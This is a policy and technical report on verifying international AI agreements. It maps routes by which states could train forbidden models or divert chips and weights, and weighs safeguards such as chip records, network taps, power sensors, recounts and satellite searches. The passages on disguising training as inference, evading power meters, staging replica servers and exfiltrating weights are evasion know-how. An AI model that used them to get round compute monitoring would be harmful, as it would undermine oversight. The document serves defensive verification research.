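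For these five states, the agency does a narrower diversion path analysis. Its one generic objective is to detect material leaving safeguards at those facilities when the agreement doesn't allow it. At a selected enrichment plant, for example, analysts would consider whether the state could remove the natural uranium going in, the enriched product, the depleted uranium or material from the enrichment process itself. They would not consider a secret plant elsewhere, because the agreement doesn't prohibit one.

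An AI version of this narrower analysis would cover routes 1 and 2 at the selected data centres and leave out the other four. That would not be enough for an agreement led by the United States and China, as Scher and colleagues propose. Both governments would have to accept a much broader examination of their AI industries than they have accepted of their nuclear industries.

Allen and colleagues propose extending the full method to arms reductions by nuclear-armed states. They add two kinds of step to the usual four: diversion from the military fuel cycle and processing at military facilities. Steps that a treaty permits stay in the network with a detection probability of zero, because nobody needs to monitor them.

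That rule shows how much an exemption can matter. If a state may make weapons material in its military plants, Allen and colleagues expect it to use those plants rather than its safeguarded civil facilities. Inspecting the civil facilities would reveal little about its weapons programme. An AI agreement that exempted military data centres would have the same weakness. A government could train the model there, and even perfect coverage of the six routes elsewhere would not prevent it.

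If a treaty also covered military facilities, those facilities would need much more monitoring, and inspectors would have to verify the first declaration and understand past production. This makes route 3 especially important for AI chips. But a state with a legal weapons industry shows many of the signs that would be suspicious elsewhere. The United States and China likewise have large legal AI industries, so specialised chips, cooling equipment and skilled staff would be weak evidence of a violation in either country. Allen and colleagues conclude that inspectors might need much more intrusive access than arms control agreements have given them so far.

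A weapons treaty also has no agreed equivalent of a significant quantity. A few extra warheads may not change the military balance between two states that have hundreds, but even one could be a sign of wider cheating. Allen and colleagues therefore suggest separate quantities for detection and for strategic importance. An AI agreement could do the same with chips. Inspectors might investigate whenever 16 H100-equivalents went missing, while governments reserved their strongest response for the loss of enough chips to train a dangerous model within months.

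## Routes that use declared data centres

Routes 1, 2 and 6 can all begin at a declared data centre, which inspectors can visit. In route 1 the state uses the chips there for a forbidden run, in route 2 it removes them, and in route 6 someone copies a model stored there.

| Route | Step | Sign it leaves | Safeguard that could catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Forbidden run on declared machines | Log the run as something else, or leave it out | False or missing entry in the work log | Re-running a sample of logged work, accounting for chip time |
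| | Train the model | Power pattern, traffic between chips | Chip records, network taps, power sensors |
| | Send the results out | Traffic that declared work doesn't explain | Taps on outside connections |
| 2. Declared chips moved to a hidden site | Take chips out of the racks | Broken seal, empty slot, chip that stops responding | Seals, cameras, location checks |
| | Report a full inventory | Missing serial number, hardware that doesn't work | Recounts, requests to return a chip |
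| | Carry the chips out | Camera footage, shipping records | Cameras, document checks |
| 6. Trained weights stolen or transferred | Gain access to the weights | Entry in an access log | Access controls, interviews |
| | Copy them out of the site | Outgoing traffic or a storage device | Taps, limits on outgoing data, searches |
| | Run or train the copy elsewhere | Usually none at the declared site | Search for hidden sites |

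### Six layers for checking declared work

To detect route 1, inspectors need evidence of what the chips did. The six layers that Baker and colleagues propose would each supply a different kind:

| Layer | What it observes | What it needs | What is still unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Software and data each chip used | Chips that both sides trust | Proving that the hardware matches its design and resists tampering |
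| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Vetted devices on the cables | Showing that the traffic came only from declared work |
| Analog sensors | Physical signals such as power use | Sealed sensors and a trusted cluster for re-running work | Predicting the signal of honest work and spotting faked work |
| Whistleblower programmes | What staff know | Safe ways to report, and protection from the state | Whether anyone would come forward |
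| Interviews | Staff accounts and contradictions between them | Access to staff | Whether accomplices can lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Human sources and intercepted communications | Capable intelligence agencies | Whether other countries can check the findings |

Baker and colleagues think a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself. But they expect that operators could get around the three technical layers until those have had much more research and testing. The three layers that rely on people could start sooner.

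The layers are also designed for work that occupies thousands of chips for several months. A run on that many chips could pass the strictest limit within weeks or even days, so inspectors would have to catch much shorter runs.

Existing proposals rely more on inspectors than on technical checks. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include on-site inspectors, four include devices outside the chips, and three include re-running declared work.

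### Records kept by the chips

A chip with the right security features can sign a record of the software and model it used. *PAL*M* (2026) describes a prototype that does this for large language models. On three small models, recording whole sessions of inference (running a trained model to answer requests) added 3.6% to 11% to the computing time. Recording a single prompt added 43% to 64%, because the prompt itself took so little computing time. The extra computing time for continuous records therefore seems manageable, but inspectors would still have to trust the chip that produces them.

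A chip could also count its own operations, which would suit an agreement based on a training limit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) classes this as needing further research because no working prototype exists. One proposed design would spread 10,000 small security blocks across the chip and use less than 1% of an H100's transistors. The paper cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years to get enough of the new chips into use.

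H100s already have performance counters, but these are meant for debugging, and an operator can access them through the firmware. The same weakness affects a chip's readings of its power, temperature and activity. Rahman and Tajdari trained a classifier on such readings. Its accuracy averaged 98% across twenty kinds of disguised training but was only 43% on the hardest. Even a perfect classifier would fail if the operator supplied false readings.

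### Network taps

Inspectors can place taps between chips or on the data centre's external connections. Traffic between chips is useful evidence because chips exchange large model updates during conventional training, whereas inference mostly produces text. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests using this difference to restrict training as well as detect it. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast internal connections but an external link too slow for training updates. However, *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* explains that checks based on limiting communication are weaker against reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, because this kind of training needs less communication between machines.

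*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* gives a detailed design for monitoring a data centre's outside connections. A device computes a hash of all the data that passes through them. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. The inspectors receive only the hashes. Later they choose some at random, and the operator must send the original data to a secure facility that checks it against the declared work. Passive optical splitters let each side watch what the other's equipment sends, so they don't need a processor they both trust.

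If a fraction *f* of the records is false and inspectors check *k* of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is:

1 − (1 − f)^k

With 3,200 checks, inspectors have a 96% chance of catching an operator who falsifies one record in a thousand. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on the size of the data centre, which makes sampling practical even at very large sites.

The device is still a proposal, though its designers estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months. It would detect the results of a forbidden training run only as they left the building, so it would detect little if a state kept the model inside.

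### Power and other analog sensors

An inspector who uses their own sensor does not have to trust the operator's readings. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even on models it had not seen.

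The researchers then made 680 recordings of training disguised as inference, using four disguises. They tested a classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three. It detected three of the disguises at least 99% of the time and the hardest one 48–88% of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule that looks for the brief dip in power when training updates the model's parameters raised the rate for the hardest disguise to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28–69%, so an operator would have needed more chip time, which is itself a sign of disguised training.

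Inspectors can't collect examples of every way to disguise covert training in advance. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) avoided the need for such examples by training a monitor only on permitted work and treating anything else as suspicious. On one H200, the monitor detected all 188 scored episodes of training hidden within declared inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

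These results are very good for one chip running a small model, but they would be harder to use across a data centre. If 10,000 chips each had a sensor with the same false alarm rate, inspectors would receive more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. That rate is uncertain because it is based on a single false alarm, but even a rate a hundred times lower would produce about 270 a day. An alarm also shows only that the chip did something undeclared, which may have been harmless.

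The monitor depends on an accurate recording of permitted work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recording, the monitor raised an alarm almost constantly while the chip was idle, so inspectors would have noticed the mistake. With another faulty recording, the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarm on declared work. Inspectors would therefore have to witness the recording and regularly test the monitor with training they arranged themselves.

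A meter on the whole building's power supply would need much less equipment. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method for detecting the rhythm of training, in which chips compute and then exchange results about once a second. The method caught at least 96% of undisguised runs with a 1% false alarm rate. The most effective of eight disguises hid up to 73% of five-minute observations, but a full day of monitoring still caught at least 87% of the runs that used it. In small-scale tests, training with that disguise needed 93–267% more computing to reach the same result.

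The building's power data came from a simulation, so these figures only estimate how the method might perform at a real site. Other work with a similar rhythm could also trigger it.

### Re-running work and accounting for all computing time

The sensors above are meant to identify the type of work. Compute accounting is used to check whether the declared work explains all the time the chips were available. The operator logs every job, inspectors verify the log, and the unexplained chip time must be too little for a forbidden run.

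At the useful speed assumed earlier, 4 × 10^14 operations per second, an H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour. Dividing the limit by that figure gives the chip-hours a forbidden run would need. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 87.6 million chip-hours a year, so its operator would have to account for the following shares:

| Limit on operations | Chip-hours needed to reach it | Share of the year's chip-hours | Share the operator must account for |
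|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 690,000 | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| 10^25 | 6.9 million | 7.9% | 92.1% |
| 10^26 | 69 million | 79% | 21% |

Accounting would be fairly easy under the loosest of these limits and very demanding under the strictest.

Inspectors can check the log by re-running a random sample of jobs. Suppose an operator hides a run of 10^24 operations by giving false entries for 0.8% of the year's work. If the log consists of equal segments and a re-run always exposes a false one, about 290 checks would give inspectors a 90% chance of finding at least one false segment. But re-running needs a cluster that both sides trust with secret models and data, and the same computation doesn't always give exactly the same result. Baker and colleagues also want tests to detect code and data that an operator has designed to pass a partial re-run.

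A sample of logged jobs can't reveal work that the operator left out of the log. Inspectors need an independent estimate of how much the chips did in total, and power is an obvious source because every operation uses energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work a power meter could miss:

hidden operations ≤ [(r_high − r_low) × declared operations + E] / r_hidden

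Here *r_high* and *r_low* are the highest and lowest plausible energy per declared operation, *r_hidden* is the lowest energy per hidden operation, and *E* is the uncertainty about energy used for anything else. On an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, declared operations used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and hidden operations used as little as 0.51. The uncertainty about each declared operation's energy use therefore leaves enough energy for (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51, or about 2.1, hidden operations.

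The hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free. Under both constraints, hidden work could in the worst case equal 116% of the chip's capacity for declared work. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work might use a simpler number format that runs faster. In an actual test, the researchers ran hidden work equal to 41% of capacity without raising total energy above what honest work could explain. Power readings are therefore weak evidence of how much computing took place, though they can be good evidence of what kind it was.

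Re-running the declared work would reduce the uncertainty, because inspectors could measure its energy use themselves:

| What inspectors know or assume | Most hidden work the meter could miss |
|---|---|
| Power use and number format of declared work | 116% of capacity |
| Also the energy use of declared work, from re-running it, and the chip's clock speed | 34% |
| Also that hidden work resembles the AI work the researchers measured | 7.1% |
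| Also that the chip was never cold and idle | 5.9% |

The improvement to 34% depends on knowing the clock speed, and no method of observing it from outside is ready for use. Without the clock speed, the figure stays at about 100%. Kimpson and colleagues also leave open how to extend the calculation from one chip to a data centre. If the best figure, 5.9%, held for 10,000 H100s, hidden work could still reach 10^24 operations in about 20 days. Power accounting could help enforce a limit of 10^26 operations, but it is far too imprecise for the strictest limit.

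If inspectors can't resolve their doubts, they can ask the operator to switch off the chips and then verify that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this last resort a major reason why declared sites are easier to control than hidden ones. A shutdown would also stop all permitted work, so governments would probably reserve it for serious cases.

### Chips that leave the building

In route 2, inspectors have to notice that chips are missing before the state can use them elsewhere. The sampling formula for plutonium containers also works for chips. In a data centre with 10,000 chips, inspectors who want a 90% chance of finding at least one missing would have to check:

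| Chips missing | Chips to check |
|---|---|
| 16 | 1,340 |
| 100 | 230 |
| 1,000 | 23 |

Inspectors can easily detect a large diversion with a small recount if they arrive in time. A monthly count might come too late, so they also need a way to detect diversions between visits.

Seals and cameras can fill that gap. A seal on a server or rack shows whether anyone has opened it, so inspectors can concentrate on the racks with broken seals. Cameras show who opened a rack and what they took out. Operators sometimes need to open racks to replace failed chips, so the agreement would need a procedure for repairs. Cameras are familiar technology, but Baker and colleagues list tamper-proof server enclosures among the equipment that someone has to design and manufacture.

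A recount must also confirm that the hardware is genuine. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe a US indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro for allegedly smuggling chips to China. The alleged scheme used non-working replica servers with manufacturer labels and serial numbers to make inspectors think the real ones were still there. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether equipment runs and examine the labels for tampering.

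They also rate several checks that the United States could introduce for exported chips within about a year:

| Check | Maturity | Expected effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Shipping and sales documents | Relatively established | Low |
| On-site inspection | Established | High |
| Remote video inspection | Relatively established | Medium |
| Short-notice request to return a chip | New | High |
| Location check by response time | New | High |

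These ratings are based on judgement rather than tests. A return request is appealing because a replica or a video can't satisfy it. Video is cheaper than a visit, but an operator could stage it or generate it with AI.

A location check measures how quickly a chip answers a signal from a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so an answer that arrives after time *t* means the chip is no farther away than:

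distance = (speed of light × t) / 2

If a chip responds to a server's query within one millisecond, it is within 150 kilometres of that server. This check is useful for detecting chips smuggled to another country, but less useful if a state moves them to a hidden site across town. A chip switched off for transport doesn't respond at all. A missing response is a reason to send an inspector, although the chip may have failed.

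The check also has to identify which chip is answering. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for locating chips through mobile networks, notes that Nvidia's own verification service confirms a chip's software state but not its location. Current location checks identify the chip by a secret key stored inside it. Someone with physical access and advanced equipment might extract the key and let another device answer in the chip's place.

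Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, tested an alternative that identifies chips by tiny manufacturing differences. A server sends a random number, and the chip runs a program whose result depends on that number and the hardware. In 480 runs on 24 H200s, they matched a single result to the correct chip 98.8% of the time, and 100% of the time when they used the better of two results. They still need to show that fingerprints remain stable as chips age, move and change temperature.

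Timing may be a harder problem. Each run took about 2.9 seconds, so a variation of only 0.1% would add 2.9 milliseconds of uncertainty, or about 435 kilometres. Tee and Happel recognise that the program must take a consistent time and nobody must be able to speed it up. For now, the fingerprint is better evidence of a chip's identity than of its location.

### Copied weights

Copying weights removes nothing from the inventory, so route 6 leaves few physical signs. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Copying it over a connection of 100 gigabits per second, which is typical for a large data centre, would take less than three minutes. The transfer would use trivial power compared with training.

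Security at the site therefore has to control access and outgoing data. Operators can restrict who may handle the weights, keep records of access and search for storage devices. They can also limit the speed of outgoing connections. At one megabyte per second, copying the same model would take 23 days, which would give operators much more time to notice. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes strong security to keep weights inside a data centre and close monitoring of everything that happens there.

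The proposed fingerprinting device could also help with this. It is meant to remove hidden messages from the timing and headers of network traffic, and to record everything else. But inspectors would check that record afterwards, so they might discover a theft only when the copy was already gone. The design also assumes that someone prevents data from leaving through secret transmitters or other routes that bypass the monitored cables. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes requiring new chips to have features that make models harder to steal.

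Such measures work best against theft, because the operator and the inspectors both want to prevent it. If a government decides to give a model to an ally, the people who control security would also be making the transfer. Inspectors would then depend much more on their own taps and on staff willing to report it.

A limit on training doesn't by itself cover the recipient, who can run the copied model without doing any training. The recipient could also adapt it with far less computing than the original run. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, 16 H100s could train the copy for about six months before reaching the limit on further training. To cover route 6, an agreement would need separate rules on who may hold a model, how they must protect it and whether they may transfer it.

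## Routes that use chips missing from the count

Routes 3, 4 and 5 start with chips that never entered the chip registry, the record of which AI chips exist, who holds them and where they are. Seals and recounts don't cover these chips because they protect only chips that inspectors already know about.

| Route | Step | Sign it leaves | Safeguard that could catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Chips left out of the opening declaration | Omit existing chips | Sales with no matching declared chips | Audit of makers' and sellers' records |
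| | Explain the gap, for instance as scrapped chips | No remains, no disposal records | Inspection of scrapped hardware |
| 4. Chips bought or smuggled from abroad | Buy through a front company | A buyer with nowhere to run the chips | Checks on customers |
| | Ship the chips onward | Imports that exceed what the buyer has installed | Customs records, visits to the buyer |
| 5. Chips made in secret | Obtain machines and memory | Orders to a handful of suppliers | Tracking of equipment and parts |
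| | Make and package the chips | A large, specialised plant | Inspections, intelligence |

All three routes then need a hidden site where the chips can run.

### The opening declaration

An agreement would begin with each state declaring the AI chips it already has. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes an approach in which inspectors visit to confirm the declaration, then monitor the chips using cameras or features inside the chips. The approach favours tracking chips over searching for secret data centres because such sites may be hard to find, developers can spread one training run across many of them, and only a few companies make the chips.

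Visits can confirm that declared chips exist. To find omitted ones, inspectors need figures from someone other than the state, such as the companies that made and sold the chips. The audit is then a subtraction:

expected chips = chips bought + chips made at home − chips exported − chips scrapped
gap = expected chips − declared chips

Suppose sellers delivered one million chips to a state that makes none, and its companies exported 50,000 and scrapped 30,000. The state should declare 920,000. If it declares 900,000, it has to explain the other 20,000.

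Each term in the count can be wrong. Chip makers often deliver to companies that assemble servers, so their records may not show where a chip ended up. A claim that chips were scrapped is hard to check unless the owner kept the remains. Foreign sales records don't help count chips made at home. The research group Epoch AI relies on outside analysts to estimate the chip output of the Chinese company Huawei, according to its *Methodology*. Inspectors would need the books of Huawei and its suppliers. They would also need records from before the agreement, because a state could start hiding chips while it was still negotiating.

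### How many chips exist

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's count of frontier AI chips and give a total of 20.2 million. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of these to an owning company. It attributed about 1.1 million of the other 4.5 million to China and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

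The figures are probably in H100-equivalents rather than physical chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Google's computing capacity at around 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, which also implies a total of about 20 million. Inspectors count physical chips, and some newer chips have the computing capacity of two or more H100s. A gap of one million H100-equivalents could therefore be fewer than 500,000 newer chips.

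The gap is also about as large as an error that Epoch AI corrected in its own count in April 2026, after finding that it had counted some of Oracle's chips a second time under "Other" (*Changelog*, 2026). The error had added about one million H100-equivalents, or 5% of the total.

Even without mistakes, the count is approximate. Most of the 90% confidence intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two, so an estimate of one million chips might have a range of 700,000 to 1.4 million. Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips. The figures in its *AI Chip Owners* leave out unsold stock and identify the chips' owners but not their locations.

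The total also goes out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page lists an update to the sales data on 24 November 2026. Epoch AI estimates that world capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If capacity was 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, it would reach about 60 million by that update at the same rate. A 5% error would then be 3 million H100-equivalents.

Governments could count chips much more accurately than an outside research group, because they can require companies to hand over serial numbers and delivery records. They would need that accuracy because a gap of 1,000 chips would matter under the strictest proposed limit, and no estimate based on company revenue can reveal a gap that small.

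### When the books do not balance

Nuclear inspectors have long had to interpret gaps of this kind. For each accounting period at a plant, they calculate the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = opening stock + material received − material removed − closing stock

In a plant that handles liquids or powders, MUF is rarely zero, because every measurement has some error. Suppose a plant processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, and the standard error of the balance is 1% of that, or 80 kilograms. If inspectors accept a 5% chance of a false alarm, they investigate when MUF exceeds 1.645 × 80, or about 130 kilograms. A diversion would need to be about 260 kilograms, or 33 significant quantities, for MUF to have a 95% chance of exceeding that threshold.

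A small MUF is therefore consistent with honest operation but doesn't prove it. A large one shows that something is wrong, and inspectors have to investigate whether the cause is a faulty instrument, a bookkeeping mistake, material stuck in the pipes or a diversion.

Sealed fuel assemblies are simpler to account for because inspectors can count them, so measurement error can't explain a missing one. Chips can also be counted, so a complete registry should balance exactly. Today's public count, however, has a margin of error, like the plutonium plant's, because analysts infer the number of chips from revenue.

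It also balances only for the world as a whole. A nuclear plant has its own accounts, so a gap points to a particular building, but a million chips missing from the world total could be anywhere. A registry would need a separate balance for each owner and each shipment.

A narrower balance, for the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, leaves about 50,000 chips unexplained, or about 111,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites reporting that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The unexplained chips may have gone to China, but the gap alone doesn't show that, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none did. C4ADS (2026), a group that investigates illicit networks, describes the company's ownership as opaque, with possible ties to China.

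### Smuggled chips

The best evidence on route 4 comes from American export controls, which have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure equals about a third of China's computing capacity and 3% of the world's.

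Epoch AI reached its estimate in two ways. The first starts from known cases of diversion, which add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. The researchers reduced that figure to allow for false or exaggerated allegations and for chips that never reached China, then scaled it up to account for undiscovered cases. Their central assumption is that about 25% of diversion is detected, a rate based partly on how often tax evasion and corporate fraud are detected. This gave a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

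The second method uses the resale market inside China. The researchers multiplied the number of sellers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sold in a year (about 200 to 12,000), and added an allowance for buyers who deal directly with suppliers abroad. This gave a median of 700,000 chips. The final estimate combines the two methods, with more weight on the diversion cases.

The estimate of how many chips have been diverted depends most on the detection rate, which no one has measured. If investigators had confirmed the diversion of 100,000 H100-equivalents, the true total would be 400,000 at a 25% detection rate, 1 million at 10% and 125,000 at 80%.

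Two earlier estimates are lower but overlap with this one. One is from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and the other from the newsletter ChinaTalk:

| Estimate | Period | Median, H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

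The agreement is weaker support than it seems because the three estimates are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI used part of the CNAS model for its resale estimate. All three also depend on patchy market evidence. The evidence in CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) includes reports from six news outlets and 132 listings for restricted chips that CNAS found on three Chinese online marketplaces. The implied stock was around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS called the data "patchy and likely unreliable".

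Court cases provide firmer evidence, but most allegations remain unproven. In the largest, the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants sent $2.5 billion of servers to a front company and that the company passed most of them on to China. Epoch AI estimates that the $2.5 billion of servers amounted to about 141,000 H100-equivalents. The indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth in China. Prosecutors also allege that the front company could not store or use so many servers, which a visit might have revealed.

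Authorities in Singapore arrested three people suspected of diverting servers worth $390 million. A much smaller American case against Hao Global, in which 1,776 H100s are believed to have reached China, ended in a plea deal. In September 2026, C4ADS identified 50 shipments of restricted chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. The shipments were worth $13.4 million, enough to buy several hundred H100s, while the strictest draft allows only 16 outside monitored sites.

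Some people dispute the scale of smuggling. The Decoder reports that an American official considers it an established fact, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has denied that there is any evidence of diversion. It also cites Bloomberg's finding that 39 planned data centres in western China expected to use more than 115,000 restricted chips. These plans don't show that the chips arrived, but the indictments and the plea deal make a blanket denial hard to sustain.

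Reselling restricted chips is legal in China, so sellers advertise and talk to journalists. Under an agreement, a government that wanted chips for a secret project could buy them directly, leaving no such market to observe. China could also omit chips smuggled in before the agreement from its opening declaration. The makers' records might place those chips in Malaysia, so an audit of sales to China would not reveal the omission.

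### Making chips in secret

Koopmanschap and Barten judge that no state could secretly produce frontier AI chips today, because the plants are too large and complex. Production also depends on very few companies:

| Stage | What it does | Who dominates it |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | Prints the finest circuit patterns on silicon | ASML is the only maker of the machines |
| Fabrication | Turns silicon wafers into processors | TSMC makes almost all the most advanced ones |
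| High-bandwidth memory | Supplies data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron |
| Advanced packaging | Joins the processor and memory into one unit | TSMC, with no rival at similar scale or yield |

A secret producer would need all four. If it could make processors but not the memory, it would have to order memory from one of three companies, and inspectors could check those companies' sales. As a last resort under an agreement, governments could also halt production, since only a few plants are involved.

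China is a partial exception because it already makes AI chips. IFP, an American think tank, wants to bar exports of deep ultraviolet immersion machines, an older kind of lithography machine, because China can use them to make these chips. IFP also describes high-bandwidth memory as a critical component that China needs. China's chip plants are too large to be secret, but inspectors would have to verify what they produce.

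Production records could hide missing chips much as a plutonium balance can hide missing plutonium. Some chips on every wafer are defective, and the share that work is called the yield. Suppose a declared plant makes 100,000 chips a month and reports a yield of 60% when the true yield is 61%. The difference would leave 1,000 working chips a month outside the registry. If they were as fast as H100s, one month's worth could pass the strictest limit in about four weeks. To check the yield, inspectors could count the defective chips and compare output with deliveries of memory.

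A secret chip plant could become more practical if the computing needed for a dangerous model kept falling. A government might then accept old machines, low yields and slow chips, just as Iraq accepted an inefficient way to enrich uranium. It would need 10,000 chips with a tenth of an H100's speed to equal 1,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten recommend tracking chip-making equipment as well as chips, though they expect a secret plant to be larger and easier to find than the hidden computing site it supplied.

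### The covert project in "AI 2040: Plan A"

"AI 2040: Plan A", a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, includes the most detailed estimate of how much computing a state could hide. In the scenario, the United States and China agree around 2030 to move AI chips into data centres that both can audit. One branch follows a covert Chinese project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or about 0.25% of the roughly 200 million in the world at the start of 2029.

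Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who contributed some of the scenario's text, explains how the two governments would find the rest. Most chips are in enormous data centres that are hard to hide, and customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would help trace the others. The post says this would locate 98.5% of existing chips.

The missing 1.5% is close to the top of the AI Futures Project's own range. The project estimates with 80% confidence that a competent Chinese effort begun a year before the deal could obtain 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. A reader quotes this estimate in a comment on the project's follow-up post, *Additional research for Plan A*, and puts the median at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, three times the figure in the scenario. According to the reply, this is before accounting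 for detection.

The plan estimates that a covert project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. It treats computing as a key driver of progress, and about half of the 200 million H100-equivalents would be used for AI research, about 200 times the covert project's total. The declared projects would also improve mainly by using more computing, because new algorithms, unlike chips, would spread to the covert project. The plan expects lie detectors and better monitoring to have settled by 2040 whether such a project exists.

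One critic asked why the project would need more than ten years when the deal begins only about a year before superintelligence would otherwise arrive and the project could use all published research. The authors again point to the shortage of computing. Others asked what would stop the project from rediscovering banned algorithms or finding a far more efficient design closer to the human brain. A reply quoted in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* is that sudden leaps of this kind have been rare at much less than frontier scale. That is a reasonable basis for a forecast, but weak assurance for a government that would have to rely on it for a decade.

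Other critics think the concern is overstated. One argued that governments frightened enough to sign such a deal would not want to cheat, that spies would probably expose a covert project, and that most of its chips would fail after about five years. Another commenter replied that each side could still gain by building a slightly more powerful AI than the deal allowed. The point about failing chips is stronger, because a project that needs more than ten years would have to replace its hardware through continued smuggling or secret production, giving inspectors more chances to notice it.

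The 500,000 H100-equivalents are tolerable in the scenario only because the declared projects stay far ahead. Under a fixed ban on training, the same chips would pass 10^24 operations in about 83 minutes and 10^26 in six days. The AI Futures Project draws a similar contrast when comparing its plan with dismantling the chip industry. In its view, a covert project with 100,000 chips would gain little under Plan A but might gain a real advantage if everyone else had stopped. Team members disagreed about covert projects while writing the scenario and describe their uncertainty as substantial.

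## Finding hidden computing sites

Routes 2 to 5 all end with chips running at a hidden site. The chips need electricity, cooling and staff no matter how the state obtained them, and any of these can reveal the site. These signs are weaker at smaller sites.

### How the signs change with size

Koopmanschap and Barten compare sites of four sizes. They assume about one kilowatt for each H100-equivalent:

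| H100-equivalents | Power | Likely cooling | What a satellite could show | What electricity records could show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large arrays of cooling towers or chillers | A site that is difficult to conceal | A load that few other customers match |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Much more cooling than a building of that size usually has | A large, steady load, like that of some factories |
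| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Equipment that hospitals and hotels also use | A load like that of a large hospital or cold store |
| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Nothing distinctive | A load like that of many mid-size businesses |

Cooling equipment is the best visible sign of a data centre because it distinguishes data centres from most other buildings. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a 2,000-square-metre building would look odd. But cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits inside a 12-metre container, and its air conditioning would look like the units on millions of other buildings.

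Electricity records help inspectors find hidden sites because AI chips run day and night, whereas most businesses use much less power when they close. At 10 MW, inspectors would have a fairly short list to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres of that size worldwide, which is probably too low, and the list would also include factories and cryptocurrency mines. At 100 kW, the estimate rises to between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres, and many other businesses have similar loads.

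Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could find most sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody had tried to hide them, but that smaller sites would be much harder to detect. They can't rule out that a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents would escape notice if a state tried to hide it.

How useful satellites are for finding hidden sites depends on the limit the agreement sets. Under the loosest proposed limit, inspectors could ignore any site with fewer than about 16,000 H100s, so satellites could reveal most of the sites they needed to find. Under the strictest, a site with 1,000 H100s could complete a forbidden training run in a month, and satellites would probably miss a site that small.

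Other sensors are more useful once inspectors suspect a particular site. Aircraft can photograph a building in finer detail than satellites can, but they too show only the outside, and they need access to the country's airspace. Instruments that pick up vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions have to be close to the building, so inspectors can use them to help confirm a suspicion but not to search a whole country. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds that governments already use geophysical sensing to detect underground construction.

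### What satellites have found so far

The 10 MW figure rests mainly on one piece of open research, a program that Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. In Clymer's sample, the program detected every site above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

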